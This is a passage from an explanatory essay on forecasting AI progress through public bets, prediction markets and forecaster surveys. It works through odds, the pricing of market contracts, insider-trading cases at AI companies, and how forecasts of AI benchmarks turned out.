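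Barnett's concession was mostly about benchmarks, and he didn't adopt the view he had bet against. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047, which was still much later than the LessWrong post suggested. He said his basic model of AI hadn't changed, because regulation, war and other delays could still keep impressive software from transforming the world.

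Mathematics also produced a bet with no money at stake. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, disagreed about how suddenly AI progress would come. They struggled to find a question that would test their disagreement before it was too late to matter. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano wrote in February 2022, records the best question they had found, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

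The winner would get "epistemic credit". If an AI won gold, the evidence would favour Yudkowsky's 16% over Christiano's 8% by two to one, or one bit. If none did, it would favour Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to raise his probability if he wanted more credit for winning. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits if an AI won gold, but lost more if none did.

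Readers would have learned less from a money bet than from these two numbers. If Yudkowsky had staked $12 against $88, the break-even probability would have been 12%, and each bettor would have expected to make $4. Readers would have known only that one put the probability above 12% and the other put it below.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's olympiad, just enough for gold. OpenAI said its model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Christiano had promised on Manifold to concede after a credible announcement that an AI built before 15 July had done this. The market resolved YES in December, and a reader of the original post reported that Christiano had confirmed it.

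Christiano had also written down in advance how much a loss should change his mind. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he thought the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it had little bearing on whether progress is usually continuous. Forecasters rarely set this out before losing, when they have no temptation to play the result down.

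The gold was a bit lucky. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, and found that five of the year's problems were easy or medium and the sixth was very hard. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated medium or easier. AI systems could already solve problems as hard as the five, and neither model solved the sixth. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability, since the models got five proofs right with one submission each.

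Christiano had pointed out in 2022 that a machine would have four chances at gold and might get an easy year. He had also given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any of the four olympiads, and no AI did so in 2025. He was still wrong about gold, but the result was weaker evidence of a sudden leap than a gold medal may seem to be.

### Reputation, wealth and unpaid debts

The stakes in all these bets are small compared with the reputations of the people who made them. When Caplan bet $100 on the end of the world, a reader mocked the idea that such a small sum could prove anyone's sincerity about something so serious. The objection is sound, because reputation can change the break-even probability. Suppose a blogger bets $100 at even odds, and would gain respect worth $1,000 by winning or lose respect worth $300 by losing. Counting both money and respect, the blogger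 stands to win $1,100 or lose $400, and so breaks even with a 27% chance of winning instead of 50%.

Reputation can also make people more careful. Someone who dreads public embarrassment may need to be 80% sure before accepting an even bet. Outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger, so a small bet gives only a rough bound on the bettor's probability. The terms of a bet are often more useful than the money, and Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money on theirs.

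The economist Tyler Cowen, who lost a bet to Caplan about unemployment, had a different complaint. A reader commenting on Caplan (2016) quoted his view that the end of a bet becomes about the bettors' relative status. Another reader replied that this would have been more persuasive before Cowen lost. Cowen still has a point, since Alexander admitted that his own victory post was gloating, and readers who remember who won may forget what the bet was about.

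Wealth matters too. A commenter on the crash bet noted that the same stake signals more from a student than from a rich person, and Remmelt replied that he didn't have a high income. Suppose someone with savings of $25,000 took Brundage's side and cared about percentage changes in wealth, so that losing half would hurt as much as doubling it would help. Losing $20,000 would cut those savings to a fifth, and winning would raise them by only 8%. The break-even probability would be

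ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 1.08) ≈ 95%

instead of 91%. For a millionaire it would hardly change. People who dislike risk therefore need better odds before they bet, which makes an acceptance stronger evidence of confidence and a refusal weaker evidence of doubt.

Some losers also don't pay. If the other side would pay with probability r, a bettor who stakes S to win W can expect only rW from winning, and the break-even probability becomes S / (S + rW). With winnings of four times the stake and an 80% chance of payment, it rises from 20% to about 24%. Nonpayment is most likely on the longest bets, because people have more time to die, quarrel or forget.

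If one bettor pays in advance, only the other can default. Barnett, for example, gave Caplan his $500 at the start. People who bet publicly also have a fairly good record of honesty. Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan* describes a 2011 bet that Caplan had won without noticing, because he thought it had another year to run. The loser realized this and announced that he had lost.

### When winning makes money worth less

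A subtler problem is that the arrival of advanced AI could change the value of the money won by people who bet on it. One reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer asked what there was to win if AGI arrived before 2030, since nobody would still care about the bet.

The correction has the same form as the one for unpaid debts. If winnings are worth only a fraction k of their normal value, the break-even probability is S / (S + kW). The growth bet that MacAskill's side made with Moll and Ho was at 4:1, so MacAskill's side normally needs a 20% chance of winning. But if a boom makes money half as useful, winnings of four times the stake are worth only twice the stake:

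1 / (1 + 0.5 × 4) = 1/3

The side betting on fast growth now needs a 33% chance of winning to break even. Someone who puts the chance of fast growth at 25% should therefore turn down the bet, even though it seems to offer them a profit.

The same change helps the opponents, because the money they would lose in a boom is worth less to them. They should be willing to bet against a boom even if they think it has a 30% chance, so taking the sceptical side of the growth bet doesn't show that they put the chance below 20%.

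Money can also be worth more to a bettor in the outcome where he wins. Remmelt planned to spend the $25,000 on organising resistance to AI companies after a crash had weakened them, when he thought the money would be especially effective. If a dollar had been worth 1.4 times as much to him then, his break-even probability would have been 12.5%, the same as the 1 in 8 he later gave. The bet was partly insurance for him, and people often buy insurance even though it loses them money on average.

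One remedy is to bet shares instead of dollars. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a bet that Barnett wins if gross world product or energy use jumps 30% above its previous peak in a single year by 2043. If he wins, he gets the value at that time of $4,000 invested in an index fund in July 2023, and if he loses, he pays the value of $1,000 invested in the same way, so the odds are again 4:1. If the boom doubles share prices compared with a world without one, that exactly cancels a halving in the value of money. But shares would be poor protection if the boom mostly enriched private companies or if governments taxed the gains away.

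Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet in which Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in some year by 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he loses $1,000. In dollar terms, Karnofsky breaks even if his probability of winning is 16.7%, but $5,000 would matter little in a world four times richer and perhaps a great deal in one that had collapsed, if Caplan could still pay. Caplan also decides whether he has lost, so Karnofsky must trust him a lot.

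### Lending to people who expect the end of the world

Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so a bet on it has to pay the pessimist first. In January 2017, Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan, 2017). If AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky could owe the money even after a terrible catastrophe.

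The bet works like a loan that extinction would cancel. If d is the probability of extinction by 2030, Yudkowsky gets $100 to spend now and expects to repay 200 × (1 − d). Ignoring any preference for having money sooner, he breaks even at 50%. But most people would rather have money sooner. If he values spending 2% less for each year he has to wait, the break-even probability over 13 years is

1 − 1.02¹³ / 2 ≈ 35%.

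At 4% a year it falls to about 17%, and at 5.5% it falls to zero. The bet therefore gives a very uncertain bound on how likely Yudkowsky thought doom was.

The bet reveals even less about Caplan's estimate of the risk of extinction. If he had invested the $100 elsewhere, extinction would have wiped out that investment too, so the risk doesn't affect which option is better. That depends on whether he could have earned more than 5.5% a year after inflation elsewhere, and Caplan called the deal primarily a bet on interest rates. He also faces the risk that Yudkowsky won't repay. One reader thought this risk might depend on how AI develops, and a person who expects to be dead by 2030 has less reason to save.

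Yudkowsky also warned against reading much into his side of the bet, which he said didn't necessarily represent a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, so he half-jokingly tried to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

In 2026 Caplan found a second taker, Greg Colburn, on much steeper terms. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Caplan paid Colburn $250 in return for $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world is still there on 1 January 2030. Caplan would double his money in under four years, a return of at least 19% a year. With the same 2% preference for money sooner, Colburn would have to put the probability of extinction at about 46% to break even. This bet is much more informative than Yudkowsky's because impatience explains less of the terms over a shorter period, though $250 is still a small sum.

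Caplan also argues that people who expected doom would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. The argument is strongest against people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who gives extinction by 2030 a 30% chance is very worried by ordinary standards, but still sees a 70% chance of having to repay the debt. That person should turn down Colburn's terms, and if they want to borrow, a bank will probably charge them less than 19%.

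## Prediction markets on AI

Prediction markets let people bet on AI without having to find an opponent like Caplan and negotiate with him. The site or one of its users writes the terms in advance, and anyone can take the other side of a bet. People read the price as a probability, but how reliable it is depends on how it formed.

### How traders set a price

A typical contract pays $1 if, say, OpenAI releases a certain model by the end of June, and nothing otherwise. If one trader offers 60 cents for YES and another offers 40 cents for NO, the exchange matches them, holds the dollar and gives it to whoever was right. The YES buyer risks 60 cents to win 40, so the break-even probability is 60%.

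The order book lists offers that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose it has 200 YES contracts for sale at 60 cents, 300 at 65 cents and some more at 72 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 70% buys the first 500 for $315, expects $350 back on average, and leaves the rest. The cheapest YES now costs 72 cents, so one person's opinion has moved the price. A rich trader can move it further than ten poorer traders who know more.

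The displayed probability can hide a wide gap between the buying and selling prices. When people had traded about $319,000 on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, the site showed a 65.5% chance of a valuation between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion. A YES contract cost 68.3 cents and a NO contract cost 37.3 cents. Buying NO at 37.3 is equivalent to selling YES at 62.7, and 65.5 is the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. Anyone whose probability was inside that gap had no reason to trade at those prices. For a valuation between $2 and $2.25 trillion, the site showed 7%, but the gap ran from 3.2 to 11.1 cents.

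### Hanson's automated market maker

In a quiet market, a buyer may find nobody selling. The economist Robin Hanson's solution was a program that always offers to trade and raises the price of whatever people buy. If traders have bought q1 YES shares and q2 NO shares in total, they have paid the program

b ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

minus the value of the same formula at the start, when both were zero. Each share pays 1 if it wins, in dollars or play money. The price of the next sliver of a YES share is

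e^(q1/b) / (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b)),

which is always between 0 and 1. The operator chooses b, and a larger b makes the price harder to move.

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded, so the price is 50%. To move it to 70%, a trader has to buy 100 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 85 YES shares. They cost about 51, or roughly 0.60 each, because the price rises as the trader buys. If 70% is the right probability, the shares will pay about 59 on average, for an expected profit of about 8.

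A trader who believes 70% should stop exactly there:

| Trader moves the price from 50% to | Shares bought | Cost | Expected profit if the chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41 | 22 | 6 |
| 70% | 85 | 51 | 8 |
| 80% | 139 | 92 | 5 |
| 90% | 220 | 161 | −7 |

The trader who moved the price from 50% to 70% gains about 34 if the event happens (100 × ln(0.7/0.5)) and loses about 51 if it doesn't (100 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ −51). Both results are b times the difference between the log score of the new price and that of the old one. Traders therefore have the same reason to be honest as under a strictly proper scoring rule, at least if they trade once and care only about expected profit.

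The operator can lose up to 100 × ln 2, or about 69, if traders push the price almost all the way to the right answer, and this loss is in effect what the operator pays for the information. With b at 1,000, the same move from 50% to 70% would cost a trader about 510, and the operator could lose about 690.

### Four platforms

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges that match buy and sell orders. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has regulated Kalshi as an exchange since 2020. According to Mondaq's *Reading The Tea Leaves* (2026), the CFTC fined Polymarket $1.4 million in 2022 and ordered it to stop operating in the US, then allowed it to return in November 2025. Polymarket's main site still operates from outside the US and uses cryptocurrency. Monthly trading on prediction markets grew from about $2 billion in August 2025 to $22.2 billion in February 2026, and the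 two companies handled most of it.

Manifold uses play money and an automated market maker based on the same general idea as Hanson's, but with a different formula. Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines these into a community forecast that gives recent entries more weight. Metaculus is therefore not strictly a prediction market, although people often quote its numbers alongside market prices.

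| Platform | What people risk | Who settles a disputed question |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Dollars | The exchange, under the contract's written rules |
| Polymarket (main site) | Cryptocurrency | Traditionally, a vote by holders of a separate crypto token |
| Manifold | Play money | The market's creator, though moderators can step in |
| Metaculus | A score and a reputation | The site's staff, or a panel if the question names one |

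Each method of settling a question has a weakness. Token holders may have money on the question they are voting on, and an exchange risks angering its customers. On Manifold, traders have to forecast how the market's creator will settle it as well as whether the event will happen. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and if it doesn't happen there is a 20% chance that the creator will settle the market as YES anyway. The right price is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%. Even a panel leaves some of this uncertainty, so predicting who will win the Marcus–Brundage bet partly requires predicting what its judges will think of a novel.

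Most of the money bet on AI goes into questions about companies. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reports that by 28 October 2026 people had traded $6 million on when Anthropic would go public and about $3 million on its closing value. Kalshi's customers were also betting on which bank would lead the offering, a question someone could get wrong despite understanding very well what language models can do. Other popular subjects include when new models will be released and which company's model will top a public ranking.

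Questions about AI abilities are more common on Manifold and Metaculus. Manifold hosted the markets on olympiad gold, the ARC-AGI puzzles and whether GPT-5 could improve itself. Markets with large real-money stakes therefore tend to be about business news, while those most directly relevant to claims about AGI often use only play money.

### Why distant prices mislead

A contract that pays a dollar in four years is worth less than a dollar today, even if the buyer is certain to win. At 4% interest it is worth

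1 / 1.04⁴ ≈ $0.85.

A contract on an event that everyone considers certain can therefore trade at 85 cents.

Interest also keeps the prices of very unlikely events too high, as with the contract stuck at 3%, and the effect is much larger over four years. The price of a YES contract on AGI could stay at 15% even if every trader were certain that AGI wouldn't arrive in time, and a journalist could then mistakenly report that traders give it a 15% chance.

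In the middle of the range, interest makes prices less precise without pushing them in a clear direction. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance should pay at most 0.85 × 70, or about 60 cents, for YES and about 26 cents for NO. NO is that cheap only when YES costs more than about 74 cents. If YES costs between 60 and 74 cents, this person doesn't trade, so the price doesn't reflect their estimate.

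The discount also depends on the return a trader expects from other investments. Someone who expects AI shares to return 10% a year should pay no more than 68 cents for a certain dollar in four years, so the people most optimistic about AI may be the least willing to tie up money in bets on it.

An exchange can mostly fix the interest problem by paying interest on open positions. The 4% that Polymarket was paying some holders would cancel the discount in the example. Metaculus avoids the problem because its users don't stake money, though they may feel little urgency about a score they will receive in 2030.

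Thin trading makes prices on long-range questions less reliable. In a market with b = 100, anyone can move the price from 50% to 70% with 51 units of play money. If nobody else looks at the market that month, the "crowd's forecast" is one person's opinion. Traders in a busy market have a reason to correct a mistaken price, but the reward is small when the market is small and pays out years later.

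### Manifold's record on GPT-4

GPT-4's launch on 14 March 2023 was an early test of how well a market could forecast AI news. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, a review by a Manifold employee, reports that in late 2022 traders expected a quick release, then became less confident at the start of 2023. The price jumped in February when Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, which many people suspected was GPT-4. It jumped again on 9 March, when a Microsoft Germany executive said the launch was imminent.

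The second jump wasn't much of a forecast, because traders were reacting to a public statement made five days before the launch. Their quick reaction was still useful to anyone who had missed the news. The suspicion about Bing was correct, but a separate market on it stayed at 50–60%. OpenAI had kept the secret well, so a price near 50% may have been reasonable.

Manifold's worst failure was on whether GPT-4 could solve the "Monty Fall" problem, a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show host knowingly opens a door with no prize behind it, and the contestant should switch doors. In the variant, the host trips and opens the door by accident, so switching doesn't help. Traders grew steadily more confident that GPT-4 would get this right, partly because Bing had done so in its "precise" mode, but GPT-4 got it wrong.

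Traders had good evidence, since Bing was running GPT-4. But the same underlying model can succeed or fail depending on how people prompt it. One commenter found that GPT-4 solved the problem every time if they asked whether it was sure and took its second answer. If the market's rules had allowed a follow-up question, it might have settled in the traders' favor.

These questions cover only one product and are far too few to measure calibration. A site's overall calibration doesn't establish its calibration on AI questions, because a site can be excellent on elections and poor on AI.

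*Prediction Market Odds* (Frances, 2026) describes a study by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective of Polymarket bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced below 35 cents. Across the site, these bets won 14% of the time, which would be about right if their average price was 14 cents. In military markets they won 52% of the time. Even a buyer who paid 35 cents for each of these military contracts would have made almost 50% on average, so the prices were badly wrong. The obvious suspicion is that some buyers knew what was going to happen.

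### Trading on secrets at AI companies

People at AI companies also have information that would be valuable to traders. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told staff in a memo that the company had no tolerance for such trading.

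The same report cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, which had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket wallets. The positions included bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that Sam Altman would return as chief executive after the board removed him. The bet made more than $16,000, and the wallet then became inactive.

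The most striking case involved OpenAI's web browser, released in 2025. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes 13 wallets with no earlier activity that appeared within 40 hours of the announcement and together bet $309,486 on the launch date. So many new wallets winning at once is hard to explain by chance. One person could have owned them all, and that person might have heard a rumour or been a contractor or journalist. No public evidence connects the wallets to the employee OpenAI dismissed.

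The 77 positions are weaker evidence as a group. Thousands of people bet on OpenAI, and some will make a well-timed bet from a new wallet by luck, so a later search will find such bets even if no insider traded.

Prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with insider trading in May 2026. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that the engineer, trading as "AlphaRaccoon", risked $2,754,092 on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million.

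None of the trades that prosecutors described was about what AI can do. *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, lists markets on who would be the most-searched person on Google in 2025 and who would be in the top five. Google's annual list of popular searches settled them. According to Fortune (2026), the complaint describes bets that the musician D4vd would come first, made when Polymarket's price for that outcome was close to zero, and bets of hundreds of thousands of dollars against better-known people such as Pope Leo XIV.

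Allyn (2026) reports in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* that Google put the engineer on leave and said the tool that revealed the data was open to all its employees. If so, a very large number of people could have made the same bets. The engineer faces charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, as well as a civil case from the CFTC. These are allegations, and the engineer entered no plea at the first court appearance.

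### The rules in late 2026

Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) explains that a trader in US prediction markets generally breaks the CFTC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, by deceptively obtaining or using confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. The rule doesn't ban trading on secret information as such.

An OpenAI engineer who bets on a confidential launch date runs a serious legal risk, because the engineer has a duty to the company to keep the date secret. A hobbyist who spends a month testing a public model and then bets on its benchmark score is probably safe under the federal rule, since the hobbyist produced the information and owes nobody secrecy. Kalshi's own rules are stricter and bar anyone who has access to important non-public information about an event or can influence it. Read literally, they might bar the hobbyist too.

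The ban on influence matters a lot for AI because a company's executives choose its release dates. An executive could bet on a June release and then schedule it for June. The CFTC dealt with a similar problem when the former congressman George Santos traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. It found that he had made misleading public statements to move the price, and he gave up about $17,600 in profits and paid a $17,500 penalty.

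Courts are still working out how far insider trading law applies to prediction markets. The first criminal case is against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. On 26 October 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the charges. According to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), she ruled that commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information. She did not decide whether the contracts were "swaps", a legal category on which some of the charges may depend, because that question involves facts to be settled at trial. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 7 December, according to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*.

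The CFTC is also writing new rules. On 23 November, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*, it published a final rule on what exchanges and brokers must report about these contracts, though parts won't apply until at least July 2027. The same day, Jarvis (2026) reported in *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review* that the agency had sent the White House a final rule on its broader oversight of prediction markets. On 3 December the CFTC proposed standards for how the exchanges advertise and how they reward customers.

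For now, the exchanges do much of the policing. Kalshi told ABC News for *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) that it had opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. It compares customers' names with employment records and lists of campaign staff. Polymarket's main site generally doesn't check identities, but it records every trade on a public ledger, which let outsiders spot the browser bets. Manifold uses play money, so insiders have less to gain and the authorities have less reason to get involved.

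### Whether insiders help

The case for letting insiders trade is that their trades reveal what they know. If an OpenAI employee buys YES on a launch until the price reaches 95 cents, everyone else learns that the launch is probably close. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised his site for giving people a financial reason to reveal information. The Manifold employee who reviewed the GPT-4 markets had met people at two social events who said they were trading on private knowledge, and was also glad that insiders could contribute.

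But insiders can be overconfident, because they may know a company's plans without knowing whether it will keep to them. One of those traders bet everything on GPT-4 being released by a certain date and lost, apparently because OpenAI delayed the launch.

Insiders also make more money when their trades reveal less of what they know. Suppose an insider knows that an event priced at 50 cents will happen. Buying 1,000 contracts quickly might push their average cost up to 70 cents, for a profit of $300. An insider who instead leaves an open offer at 51 cents and waits for sellers could make $490, and the price would barely move. According to the review of the GPT-4 markets, trading in a way that caused the sudden jumps in February was likewise expensive for anyone with inside knowledge.

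Even when the price moves, the public may gain little. In the browser case, the suspicious bets came less than two days before OpenAI's public announcement. Few people outside the market could have done much with two days' notice, but the people who sold those contracts lost money.

Insiders are a serious problem for anyone judging forecasters by their records. A stranger who sees that AlphaRaccoon made $1.2 million on long shots could mistake the account for a brilliant forecaster. Some people did, and Allyn quotes users of the chat service Discord telling each other to look at the account before betting. Anyone who copied its bets would also have a good record, without using any judgement about search trends.

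Outsiders can also lose money when they reason well. Suppose an event has a 50% chance on public evidence, one trader in five knows the answer, and the rest buy YES or NO at random. Out of 100 traders, 60 will buy YES if the event is going to happen, and 40 if it isn't. Anyone who sells YES therefore has to charge at least 60 cents to break even on a contract that pays $1. NO costs at least 60 cents for the same reason, so an outsider who correctly estimates the chance at 58% can't expect to profit by buying either.

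The two views are compatible because they concern different uses of a market. Somebody who only wants to know when a model will come out should probably welcome insiders, whatever the law requires. Somebody who wants to judge whether a commentator understands AI should give little weight to profits from bets on launch dates, and more to forecasts about things nobody knows yet, such as what models will be able to do in three years. But interest and thin trading distort prices most on those questions. Contracts that settle in six to twelve months, based on a public test, may be the best compromise.

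### Testing a claim against a price

A person can test their judgement against a market without trading. They record the date, the YES and NO prices, their own probability and why they disagree with the market, and they save a copy of the rules. If the result is surprising, they can use the copy to check whether a later rule change explains it. The record also means that nobody has to trust their memory of the price.

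Suppose the market price implies a 50% chance of an event and a person says 70%. If the event happens, the evidence favours the person by 70 to 50, or 1.4 to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the price by 50 to 30, or about 1.7 to one. If the true probability is 70% on every question like this, it takes on average about 36 independent questions for the evidence to favour the person by twenty to one. Smaller disagreements take far more questions to settle, so large ones are the most useful to record.

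Forecasters who compare themselves with a market should choose the questions by a rule, such as every AI contract that settles within a year and has more than $50,000 in trades. Otherwise they tend to record the disagreements they feel best about and forget the rest. They should also use the market price from the day they made the forecast. The final price is an unfair comparison because traders may have had months of extra news or an insider among them.

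The gap between buying and selling prices matters when someone claims they could have made money. In the Anthropic valuation market, the displayed probability was 65.5%, but YES cost 68.3 cents. Someone who put the probability at 80% would have expected a profit of 11.7 cents per contract, not the 14.5 cents implied by the displayed figure. Someone who put it at 67% would have disagreed with the displayed figure but had nothing to gain by trading.

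A written reason for a bet helps when something unexpected settles the question. A person might bet that a model won't pass a test by June because they think it can't reason well enough. If the company delays the model until August and it then passes easily, the person wins the bet, but their record should note that they were wrong about the model.

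## How groups of forecasters have done on AI progress

Many questions about AI have no market price to compare a forecast with. The median, or middle, answer from a survey can serve as the comparison instead.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about trends in AI, ran one of the largest such surveys between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, asking people where AI would stand at the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. The organisers promoted the survey on Twitter, through their mailing list and among people they knew.

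The respondents were therefore mostly people who already followed AI closely. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in the field, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. AI Digest had defined the term as machines that do every *cognitive* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's summary leaves out the word "cognitive" and so seems to include robots, which makes the answers look bolder than they were.

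| Measure | Starting value given | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
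| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that the AI starts with and 1 is a baseline set by human experts.

The FrontierMath median looks very accurate, but partly because two opposite errors offset each other. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the model immediately scored higher than the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement overreacted slightly, and their median was about 10% too high. The RE-Bench result is also a little lucky, since the outcome comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and an untested model might have scored higher.

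Some of the misses came from outdated starting values. AI Digest told people that the best Cybench score was 35%, because it didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, to 62%. Adding the same gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

The revenue figure was also out of date. Epoch AI puts the true starting value at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow about 3.4 times, but it grew about 4.8 times. Even from the corrected start, the forecast growth rate would have given only $22 billion, well below actual revenue. A group that expected unusually fast AI progress thus greatly underestimated how much people would pay for it. Many of the same respondents expected the public to worry about AI far more than it did.

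AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of four risks from its models. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and all three resolved YES. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three related questions are too few to show that the group forecasts such questions badly. OpenAI also complicated the questions by replacing its rating system in April 2025, which voided the fourth, about persuasion. AI Digest expected to void the one about chemical and biological threats as well, but it later resolved YES.

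About a third of respondents added ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of these ranges contained it. This is far better than in Carlini's survey, where at most half of the 90% ranges on one question could be right. But coverage ranged from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue, and people who fill in an optional range may be more careful than the rest.

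### Early and late AGI dates, same score

In the survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well on the five benchmark questions as people who expected it later. The early group's average score was −0.014 and the later group's was +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

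AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the median respondent expected such machines in 2030 and that the group was about right on benchmarks. It says this would "naively" indicate that AI is roughly on track for 2030. The qualification is important because the people who expected a later date were also about right on benchmarks.

The two groups did disagree somewhat. Respondents who expected AGI earlier tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, including on FrontierMath. But a person who expects AGI late need not expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. They may think a model can excel at tidy tests and still be far from replacing an office worker. Epoch AI identifies this gap between test performance and real work as a crucial point of difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

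A year of benchmark results provides little evidence about whether early or late forecasters are more accurate. Suppose an early forecaster predicts 45% on FrontierMath and a late one predicts 38%, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 15 points. The actual score of 40.7% then favours the late forecaster by about 1.02 to one. Even if one forecaster were right on average, a rough calculation suggests it would take about 28 independent questions with similar gaps for the evidence to favour that forecaster by 20 to one. AI Digest asked about five benchmarks, and these aren't independent because scores on them tend to rise together.

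A good score in this survey is evidence that someone can predict benchmarks a year ahead, but hardly any evidence that their date for AGI is right.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had already tried to link the accuracy of people's short-range forecasts to their long-range views. In 2022 it brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. Participants explained their reasoning, read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say.

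By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what then happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
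| AI's score on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On the olympiad, the experts were close to Christiano's figure of just under 8%, while the superforecasters were far below it.

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one in favour of the experts, but the results aren't independent, because language models improved quickly in general. Together they may be worth little more than one result, which would favour the experts by between two and four to one. The experts deserve some credit for being less wrong, though they also gave each outcome less than an even chance.

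The experts' lead also disappears outside AI. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Part of the experts' success on AI may therefore have come from a general optimism about technology that happened to be right for AI.

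Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which helped both rules. The no-change rule would have done very badly on AI benchmarks.

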